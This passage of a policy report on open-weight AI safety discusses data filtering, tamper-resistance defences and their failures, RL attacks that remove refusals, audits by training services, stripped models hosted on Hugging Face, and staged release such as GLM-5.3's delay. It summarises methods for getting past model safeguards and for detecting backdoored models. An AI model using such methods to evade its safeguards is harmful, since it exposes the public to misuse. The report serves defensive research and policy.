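O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than novices do, and models that know a subject may likewise search better than models that don't. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful than an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test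 of this in large models. The answer matters because web search accounted for much of the improvement when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss on biology.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on particular facts. They also planted false biology in the training data, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores on the threat questions.

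### Newer results on filtering

*Deep Ignorance* used small models, and larger ones might learn a subject from the little text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found instead that both token and document filtering became more effective as models grew, though their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, less than 1% as many as GLM-5.3. Models this small are too weak to have dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Token filtering hid individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. With it, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

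In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by using pretraining to make models worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as a model of the same size pretrained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

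| Defence | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Unlearning, in the third row, is training after pretraining that is meant to erase knowledge of a subject. It added little at any size. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold.

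An attacker needed only 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's study, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. The tests differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to specialist questions. Their unfiltered model was also larger and better trained, so an attacker had to recover more capability to match it.

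Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only about 1.5 million words, which anyone could download from a medical library in minutes. By the end of the fine-tuning, DETER did no better than token filtering at keeping the models from answering medical questions. These are the inventors' own tests on small models, but the growth with model size makes the method worth trying on larger ones.

Developers of biological models already use filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Many viral genomes are in public databases, so an attacker here wouldn't face the data shortage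 that O'Brien and colleagues are counting on.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A filter can remove most papers on enhancing viruses and still leave enough biology for a student or a doctor. It can't separate harmful from useful knowledge as cleanly in software security, because a programmer has to understand how an attacker could use a flaw in order to fix it. Even the published fix can help an attacker, as the Firefox experiment showed.

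Much of the skill needed for cyberattacks also comes from ordinary programming. A filter could delete attack tutorials, but the model would still learn how memory, networks and passwords work from millions of ordinary programs. Deleting those programs too would ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is the main reason many customers want it.

RL makes the problem worse because a computer can check whether an attack on a program worked. An attacker could therefore let a filtered model practise, and the model would need far fewer of the documents that were filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues list the filtering of skills that serve both attack and defence as an open question. They also mention that one form of filtering had little effect in gpt-oss, so filtering may not work even in biology.

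### Training that anticipates tampering

Filtering must be planned before pretraining, so it can't protect models that already exist. Other defences change a finished model so that later attacks on it fail. The best known is TAR (tamper attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR first uses unlearning to push the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects towards random noise. It then simulates many fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that each attack achieves as little as possible. The paper tests TAR against 28 attacks and reports resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

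Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on removing refusals, repeated some of these tests with new co-authors. They used the same model, data and software as the inventors but ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each of the three attacks was above 60%, close to the original model's score. TAR could therefore fail if an attacker just reran the same attack. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

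The way testers asked the questions mattered too. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the standard test, roughly what guessing would produce. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, it scored more than 45% before any attack, so it still had knowledge that the standard test had missed. A later version corrected this fault but gave garbled answers to many harmless biology questions.

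Outsiders later tested many more defences. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models, including five with defences built in by their inventors, and searched for the best settings for each attack. They rated the usefulness of the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. They also rebuilt seven defences and concluded that none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Their study did not cover data filtering.

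In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 defences and found that each protects a model against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. But an attacker sees the finished model and can keep training it until the weights have moved outside the protected range. To check this, they applied six defences to four models and continued the same harmful training for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release. On Llama-3.1, at the fastest training setting, every defended model finished within 0.013 points of the undefended one on harmfulness.

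One defence, VAA, did better, keeping the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. However, it cut the model's score on ordinary tests from 66% to 43% before the attack began. Each run used only one random seed, so the result might not hold up under the kind of repeated testing that revealed TAR's weaknesses.

Some of the 15 defences are designed to make the model useless if harmful training succeeds, rather than to block that training. The damage was often too mild to do this. Harmful training raised the harmfulness score of a Zephyr model with one such defence from 0.03 to 0.52, while its score on ordinary tests fell only from 57% to 50%.

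An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simpler methods, without fine-tuning, to raise the success rate of attacks on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also found that defences against harmful training were brittle when attackers changed only the prompts or the model's internal activity. These findings fit what Arditi and colleagues discovered about refusals. A defence that makes training harder offers little protection if the knowledge remains in the model and the attacker can reach it another way.

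### Defences against harmful RL

Nearly all of these tests used supervised fine-tuning. RL needs its own defence because the attacker supplies a score instead of written answers. A defender can exploit this reliance on scores, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from answers that all get the same score. The attacker therefore has nothing to reward if every answer to a harmful request is an equally unhelpful refusal.

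*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) applies this principle in a defence called Reward Neutralization. Ordinary refusals often include explanations or alternative suggestions, and an attacker's scorer can reward the ones that come closest to helping. Cao therefore used RL to train models to refuse as briefly as possible, with 60 to 80 harmful prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral with 7 or 8 billion weights.

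Cao then attacked the models with RL on 20 new prompts per subject and rated the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 10. The undefended models' scores rose from 2 or less to between 7 and 9 within 50 steps, while the defended models' scores stayed at 2 or below for all 200 steps.

Cao ran all of these tests, and no outside group appears to have published its own. TAR also looked strong until others repeated its tests, so a 200-step result from a single study is weak evidence. The defence depends on the attacker using RL alone. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the harmful answers, so it would matter much less that the model doesn't produce its own.

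Even if Reward Neutralization works as intended, it protects only against training on requests that the model refuses. The most worrying use of RL so far is to make models better at hacking, and gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the hacking tasks that testers gave them. An attacker could still train a defended model on similar tasks by rewarding each success.

### What defences cost legitimate developers

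TAR made the model much worse at tasks unrelated to weapons. Qi and colleagues found that the later version's score on school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a coding test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, 18.8% of the time on one test, up from 4.3%. A company looking for a base model would choose a different one.

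Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that accounts for such damage. At regular points during an attack, they multiply a model's safety by its ability, each scored from 0 to 1, and add up the results. A model that is perfectly safe but can do nothing scores zero. TAR came last of the 11 models they tested. The best defended model scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with only 100 questions per test.

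Filtering reduces general ability less, but it removes knowledge of a subject for every user. A vaccine laboratory that wants help with virology would have to teach a filtered model what other models have already learned. DETER would make this harder still, because it makes medicine 20 times as expensive to teach, for hospitals as well as attackers. A company that hosts a filtered model could give approved customers a library of the missing documents, but this works only while the company controls access.

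A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still help the many developers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it. Hossain and colleagues tested a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful training data, which resembles a careless company's dataset. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this case, it cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On one version of Llama, harmfulness was still 0.41 with the defence, so a company would have to test its own model.

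### What remains untested

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so they have some stake in data filtering succeeding, but much of the list concerns its weaknesses. Nobody knows how well filters work across many languages, or on images and video. A model might also work out dangerous facts from the harmless ones a filter leaves in.

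Most studies of tamper resistance focus on fine-tuning. An attacker could also merge a defended model with another, remove some of its weights, store its weights at lower precision or distil it into a new model. Researchers have shown that such changes can weaken safety, but have not systematically tested them on models built to resist tampering. Developers rarely run even basic fine-tuning tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of malicious fine-tuning before release.

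Developers could also hold back or lock part of a model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which most weights are open and the developer protects a small part that is critical to safety, for instance by encrypting it. The proposal assumes that attackers won't bypass or replace the protected part because doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues note that when a small model's developer keeps a small part of it private, attackers can easily reconstruct that part, and nobody has established how much harder this gets as models grow.

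Keeping the private part on the developer's own server would slow the model down, because a typical language model would have to contact the server for every token. Alternatively, the developer could release the model in encrypted form, so that only the developer could encrypt users' inputs for it. Users would still depend on the developer, and current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, while the *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion.

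## What can training services, model hubs and cloud providers do?

The developer of a base model can't take back its weights after publishing them, but most people who modify or run the largest open-weight models do so on another company's computers. A modified model may pass through a training service, a cloud provider that rents out the chips, a hub that stores the weights, and a company that runs the model for its users.

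| Company | What it can see | What it can refuse to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training service | The account, the training prompts, the model's answers, the numbers the customer sends back and the trained weights | Train the model or hand over the weights |
| Cloud provider | The account, the payments, and how many chips run for how long | Rent out the chips |
| Model hub | The weights, the description and the number of downloads | Host or list the model |
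| Serving company | Every request and every answer | Run the model, answer a request or keep a customer |

### Screening what customers upload

The simplest check is to read the training data before the run starts. This suits supervised fine-tuning, because the customer has to upload the answers the model will learn from. But screening examples one by one can't reliably catch harmful training. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes how harmless-looking data got such training past OpenAI's checks.

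A screener has much less to read with RL, because the customer supplies prompts and a program that scores answers, and the model writes the answers. Microsoft's researchers removed a model's refusals with a single, fairly mild prompt. A customer who wants to make a model better at hacking may supply ordinary security exercises as prompts.

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used RL on Tinker, a commercial service, to undo models' safeguards for as little as $20. On one standard set of harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b's harmfulness score, as judged by another model, rose from 0.25% to 79.2%. The trained model also began helping with a kind of software attack that was not in the training data.

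The researchers ran the scoring on their side, so Thinking Machines had no scoring code to inspect. But the prompts came from a public collection of harmful requests, which a basic filter could have recognised. The run finished, so Tinker apparently applied no such filter, or not a strict one. Tinker also generates the model's answers on its own computers and could scan them during training. Scanning would probably catch a model learning to comply with openly harmful requests. It would be less effective against training on hacking tasks, because a successful answer looks the same whoever asked for it.

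### Testing the customer's scorer

Huang and colleagues propose a way to check a scorer without seeing its code. Suppose the model writes 24 answers to a prompt. The service swaps six of them for openly harmful answers from a separate model, doesn't tell the customer which ones, and waits for the scores. It then computes

difference = mean score of the planted answers − mean score of the model's own answers

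If the planted answers average 8 and the model's own answers average 1, the difference is 7, and the scorer is evidently rewarding harm. When the difference is zero or more, the service reverses the sign of every score in the group, so training steers the model away from the answers the customer wanted.

In the main test, a fifth of the training tasks were harmful. Without the defence, a small Qwen model finished with a harmfulness score of 28.6%. With it, the model finished at 6.8%, close to its starting score, and learned the ordinary task just as well. The check missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups. An attacker who knew about the defence could raise the miss rate to about 30%, but only by giving the model misleading scores that spoiled the attacker's own training. On two other ordinary tasks, the defence was less reliable. Harmfulness scores averaged 14.5% and 22%, and varied widely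 between runs.

At first, the defence raised false alarms on up to 75% of harmless groups. A model that is new to a task fails nearly every attempt, so all the scores are zero and the difference is zero. Reversing zero changes nothing, so the false alarms did little damage. The defence increased computing time by 3.8% and memory use by 47%.

This check looks much less useful against training that adds skill. A scorer for hacking tasks measures whether an attack worked, so a planted answer wouldn't score better than the model's own attempts just because it was openly harmful. The researchers tested the check on models with at most 8 billion weights, and they used their own system because only Thinking Machines could build the check into Tinker.

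### Auditing the trained model

A service can also test the finished model before the customer downloads it. Asking it a standard list of harmful questions isn't enough, because some models misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or is written in a cipher. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 audit eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, 20 times each. Every training example for the harmful models looked innocent enough on its own to pass moderation.

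| What the agent could do | Harmful models caught, no false alarms | Harmful models caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Run a standard list of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read the data and question the model before and after training | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Use all of its tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
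| Read and question in ten separate audits, which another agent then reviewed | 49.4% | 50.7% |

More tools did not always help, because a skilled auditor can get a bad answer from even a harmless model. Some of the false alarms were partly justified. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 training runs a month, of which 20 are malicious. At the best rate in the table, the agent would catch 11 of the 20 and also flag about 100 honest customers. Nine in ten flagged customers would be innocent, so a flag could justify human review but not an automatic ban.

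The attacks were among the hardest to detect, and clumsier ones would probably be caught more often. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far behind today's models. Egler and colleagues chose it because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse parts of the work. However, all 13 models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the agent could always read a full set of training answers. After reinforcement learning, it would have only the prompts and whatever the service had saved from the run.

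Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, subtract the base model's weights from the trained model's and compare the difference with the same measurement for reference models trained to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. Given one harmful and one harmless model, the method scored the harmful one higher between 91% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 50% for guessing. It still worked almost perfectly when only 5% of the training examples were harmful.

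For models that misbehave only when they see a secret phrase, the figure was 72%, and only after the researchers had added such models to their references. Bao and colleagues have not tested the method on RL. They also assume that the auditor has a trusted copy of the base model. For an open-weight model, this is easy to get if the customer or uploader is honest about which base model they used.

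AI models may eventually do this kind of reading. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment that gave OpenAI's Astra the weights of small language models as plain text. In seven of ten runs, Astra flagged a model whose later fine-tuning was harmful. It picked the malicious add-on from a pair in 23 of 32 cases, where guessing would average 16. It never worked out what the malicious model did. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) mentions a similar test in which a frontier model failed to tell which of two small Gemma models had learned to flatter users. For now, a service would do better to rely on the other audits.

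### Identity checks and terms of service

An attacker and a defender can train models on the same hacking tasks with the same scorer, and the models may be equally good at breaking into computer systems. The customer's identity may then be the best clue to their purpose. A service could ask for proof of identity, a company registration or a description of the project before it allows long RL runs on a large model.

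Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, require Tinker customers to give accurate account information and to confirm that they aren't under sanctions. This declaration is more likely to deter legitimate businesses than criminals. Even bans can be easy to get around, as Anthropic found with Alibaba.

Under the same terms, Thinking Machines has "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do, by automated or manual review. It can suspend a customer immediately over a security risk. If it expels a customer for breaking the rules, that customer loses the usual 30 days to download stored work. The rules forbid fraud, malicious code and anything else the company considers harmful, but they don't specifically mention weapons or the removal of a model's refusals.

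Thinking Machines Lab has more specific rules for the weights it publishes itself. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, bans using them for malicious code or for weapons that could cause mass casualties, and bans removing safety measures for such purposes. The policy doesn't cover the Qwen or DeepSeek models on Tinker. Its rules still apply after a download, but to enforce them the company would somehow have to find out about violations.

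Under its May 2026 terms, Together AI also bans material that encourages crime and reserves the right to monitor customers. But customers can switch on "zero data retention", which means the company keeps their data only while processing a request. Together could still scan the data during that time, though it would have little to review if police asked about a customer a month later.

Neither company states in its terms how often it uses these powers. The $20 run on Tinker suggests that at least one company was not using its powers very strictly.

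### What a cloud provider would notice

Cloud providers already know who pays them and can check those names against sanctions lists. They can't easily tell what a customer is training, because reading the contents of rented machines would drive away most businesses. Their main warning sign is therefore the amount of computing a customer uses, which helps them spot only big projects.

Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and a job that size would not stand out among a large provider's ordinary jobs. The RL for Inkling 2 Small took about 200 times as many GPU hours and ran on 2,048 GPUs at once. Few customers rent that many, so a provider could reasonably ask each of them who they are and what the GPUs are for. Cloud checks might therefore catch an attempt to repeat what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but not an attempt to remove the resulting model's refusals.

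Resellers make it harder to check who is using a service. Thinking Machines tells its customers that some or all of its services may run on other companies' infrastructure. An infrastructure provider that checked its own customers would find that Thinking Machines is a respectable American company, but would learn nothing about the people using Tinker. The provider could require resellers to run their own checks, but it would have to trust them to do it.

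### Stripped models on Hugging Face

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of training or editing it themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the site. The count is based on labels, not capabilities, so it probably includes many small models that would be of little use in an attack.

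Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do these things if someone asks, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Models that other uploaders advertised for attacks also stayed up, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

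Hugging Face can easily find models whose safeguards have been removed, because uploaders label them to attract users. It has to decide which ones to allow. If it enforced its policy by checking names and descriptions, uploaders could write blander ones. That might be worse for honest users, who would no longer know that a model's safeguards were gone. A weights-only audit like the one Bao and colleagues propose could help with unlabelled models, but it would need further work to cover models modified by RL or direct editing.

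The people who make tools for removing refusals deny that the resulting models are weapons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool called Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removal only "turns a model into an answering machine", and he calls safety training "censorship". Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, felt "a bit torn" about whether such models belong on the site.

Weidmann has a point about security work, as Hugging Face knows from its own break-in in July. But a security team could still get a stripped model after a short identity check. Hugging Face could keep hosting these models and require a verified account to download the most capable ones. That would slightly inconvenience professionals and make anonymous downloading harder.

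### Selling access to a stripped model

GLM-5.3 is so large that most people who download a copy stripped of its refusals can't run it. The start-up Abliteration offers to run one for them. It launched its version at the end of August 2026, a few weeks after Z.ai announced the original, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company presents it as a model for offensive security work and testing other AI systems, and seems to be aiming at developers who find Claude Fable 5 too cautious.

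The company Abliteration still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, and it doesn't offer images or video. This shows that a company serving a model can add its own limits after someone has removed the trained ones. It could also keep records, look for customers who seem to be attacking real targets and close their accounts. Model hubs and cloud providers are less able to notice misuse because they don't normally see the conversations.

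Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight and that American technology was helping them do it. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen warned of a grey market for companies that want jailbroken models. Whether the product adds much danger depends on its customers, since testers gave the original GLM-5.3 many hacking tasks that it did not refuse. The stripped version matters more for requests that the original firmly refuses, which a security company is least likely to need.

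### Does it help to make misuse harder?

The main objection to all these checks is that a determined person can avoid them by downloading a model and modifying it on their own machines. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted this but told Stokel-Walker that criminals doing the work themselves is different from a site distributing the results to everyone. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes money and an experienced team, but anyone can get the modified model from Hugging Face for free, without any skill. WormGPT's buyers could have modified the free model behind it themselves, so evidently many criminals prefer not to do this work.

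Removing stripped models from a hub would probably do little to prevent hacking, though, as long as a false explanation is often enough to get the ordinary GLM-5.3 to help. Checks on training are more promising, because a false explanation can't give a model a skill it lacks.

How much those checks achieve depends mainly on the size of the model. Someone whom Tinker turned away could fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on a gaming computer the same day. To fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would have to rent a cluster and find people who could run it. It makes sense for services to concentrate identity checks and audits on the largest models and longest runs. Few customers need those, so the checks would inconvenience fewer honest ones. But the approach works only if competitors do the same, because a rejected customer can easily move to another service.

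### Costs to privacy and to small firms

If services inspected data more closely, more businesses would train on their own machines, where nobody would check their training. Training data is often a customer's most valuable asset. A rival that got hold of Bridgewater's expert labels, for example, could copy much of its work. Thinking Machines promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technologies. Taken literally, this promise would also stop the company from using customers' runs to build a better misuse detector. Tinker and Together already tell customers in their standard terms not to send them medical or financial information, so a hospital that wants to train on patients' records needs a special agreement or its own machines.

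False alarms would hurt small firms most. Thinking Machines accepts no liability for what a customer loses during a suspension, even a mistaken one. A large customer can negotiate its own agreement, but a suspension could make a start-up with one product miss its launch. Audits also cost about the same for small and large runs. A $50 audit would hardly affect the price of a $20,700 run on Kimi K3.1 Pro but would more than triple the price of a $20 run.

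Small training services would have a similar problem. For good results, Bao and colleagues' method needs four to eight reference runs for each of three kinds of training, or 12 to 24 runs for every base model a service offers. To test scorers, the service also has to train a separate harmful model and keep it secure. A company the size of Nvidia could do this for hundreds of models, but a new competitor might have to offer fewer models or skip the checks.

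## How do developers decide whether and how to release weights?

Training services and model hubs can only police models that a base developer has already published. Before publishing, the developer has more choices than releasing everything or nothing, and it can combine the five options below. Widening access step by step is called staged release.

| Option | What it can prevent | What the developer can still reverse | What downstream developers lose |
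|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights after a safety test | The release of a model that the test shows to be dangerous | Nothing after release | A few weeks, and any model that fails |
| Announce the model and release the weights later | Unmonitored misuse during the delay | The decision to release, until the day itself | Use of the model on their own machines during the delay |
| Give vetted partners access first | Attacks through flaws that the partners find and fix in time | A partner's access, unless the partner has a copy of the weights | Time, compared with the chosen partners |
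| Release a weaker model and keep the best one closed | Unmonitored use of the best model | Access to the best model | The best starting point for further training |
| Offer fine-tuning only on the developer's servers | Direct editing of the weights, and use without filters | All access, at any time | Private training data, a free choice of method and a copy to keep |

Under the top three options, the weights usually become public and the developer loses control of them. Testing gives the developer information before release, while a delay or a period of partner access gives defenders time. The bottom two options keep the strongest model under the developer's control indefinitely, but they disadvantage downstream developers more.

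A safety test protects the public only if the developer would cancel the release over a bad result. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, then published it after tests that involved fine-tuning the model for malicious use suggested that release would add little danger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of modified versions that don't refuse harmful requests have appeared since. That doesn't undermine OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had assumed in its testing that people would remove the refusals.

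While a developer delays releasing weights, it can sell access through its own servers and watch for misuse, as Thinking Machines planned to do for a week with Inkling 2 Small. Partner access can also be permanent. OpenAI offers approved security teams GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it trained to find unknown flaws and to refuse fewer risky requests. OpenAI can close a team's account if something goes wrong, but a small company that doesn't get approval has to defend itself with a more restricted model.

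In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared how eight developers handled their weights:

| Developer | Strongest model at the time | Weights released | Fine-tuning offered on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | None listed | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | Three GPT-4.1 models, and o4-mini with RL |
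| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Gemma | Five Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro |
| xAI | Grok-4 (closed) | Grok 1 | None listed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (closed) | Smaller Qwen3 models | None listed |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (open) | Strongest model | None listed |
| DeepSeek | R1 (open) | Strongest model | None listed |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 (open) | Strongest model | None listed |

Google was the only company that let customers fine-tune its strongest closed model, but it didn't offer RL. OpenAI did, but only on weaker models. A company that wanted to train a leading model by RL therefore had to use open weights. These policies can change quickly. By July 2026, Alibaba was promising to publish a model with 2.4 trillion weights.

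### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. A small group of launch partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

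Z.ai described three layers of protection: software that screens requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The company also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme, but it could enforce this only on its own servers. Axios reported that Z.ai admitted it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

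According to noze, the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

Flash has a standard MIT licence. The full model's licence copies the MIT text almost word for word and explicitly allows fine-tuning, but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, must pass a security review by Z.ai if the company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition could give Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which already have the staff to check their customers. It doesn't apply to small hosts such as Abliteration, a start-up that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 that doesn't refuse requests.

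The effect of the delay is unclear. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high in severity. Those finds show that defenders can use the models, but they came before the delay. In the model card, the document published with the weights, Z.ai acknowledges that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The card contains many benchmark scores but no results from the security assessments, so outsiders can't judge whether any finding would have stopped the release. Z.ai had also named an approximate release date before the assessments were finished, which suggests that the two weeks served more as advance notice than as a test the model could fail.

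Z.ai's two-week delay was also too short for much outside scrutiny. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues note that it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, more than three weeks after the weights appeared. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws since April, so most of the defenders' head start came from Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model, and Z.ai's delay added only a little.

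The announcement at least gave people a rough release date. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of August "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. Brockman urged companies to have AI agents search their systems for flaws immediately and suggested several OpenAI products for this, but he didn't ask Z.ai to withhold the weights. He also thought AI might eventually favour defenders, for instance by writing much more secure code.

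Fasano and colleagues were harsher, writing that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", though they accepted that defenders could benefit from it too. Z.ai justified the release by its value to defenders, arguing that a world with "open attack surfaces" also needs "an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It could have offered the scans without publishing the weights, but publishing them lets defenders work privately, fine-tune the model on their own code, and keep using it if Z.ai stops offering it.

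### Who tests for malicious fine-tuning?

A developer that tests only the finished model learns little about what others could turn it into. Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI published results from malicious fine-tuning for gpt-oss, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Both companies may have run private tests, but the public can't verify this. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment under its own safety framework, which didn't require it to publish one. The French developer Mistral had published a framework for moderating user inputs, but no plan for testing dangerous capabilities.

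Z.ai has become more open about what its models can do. CAISI noted that the company reported no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published its cyber scores along with the time limits, settings and measures against cheating, and noze welcomed these details because others could use them to repeat or dispute the tests. But the model card has no results for a version deliberately trained to be more dangerous.

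The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the model weights of any of the seven developers that had released theirs. The missing test results are more worrying than the missing safeguards. Such safeguards have done badly in outside tests, and one that fails gives little protection, but an honest test could change a developer's decision to release.

A developer could test what its model does without refusals for well under $10,000, not counting staff time or the cost of building the tests. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals, and AISI's cyber tests would cost less than $900 to run on a model like GLM-5.2. Measuring what further RL could add is far more expensive. OpenAI imagined an adversary with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, and a small developer couldn't afford to match that budget before every release.

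### The tiered proposal

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose to tie a model's openness to evidence of its safety. They don't number the tiers, but they describe four levels of access:

- Anyone can download the weights. This would probably remain the rule for most models.
- Only verified researchers can download them. This level is for frontier models that exceed a risk threshold but have clear scientific value.
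- Outsiders can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't hand over the weights.
- Nobody outside gets open access, because the model is too capable for any safe form of it.

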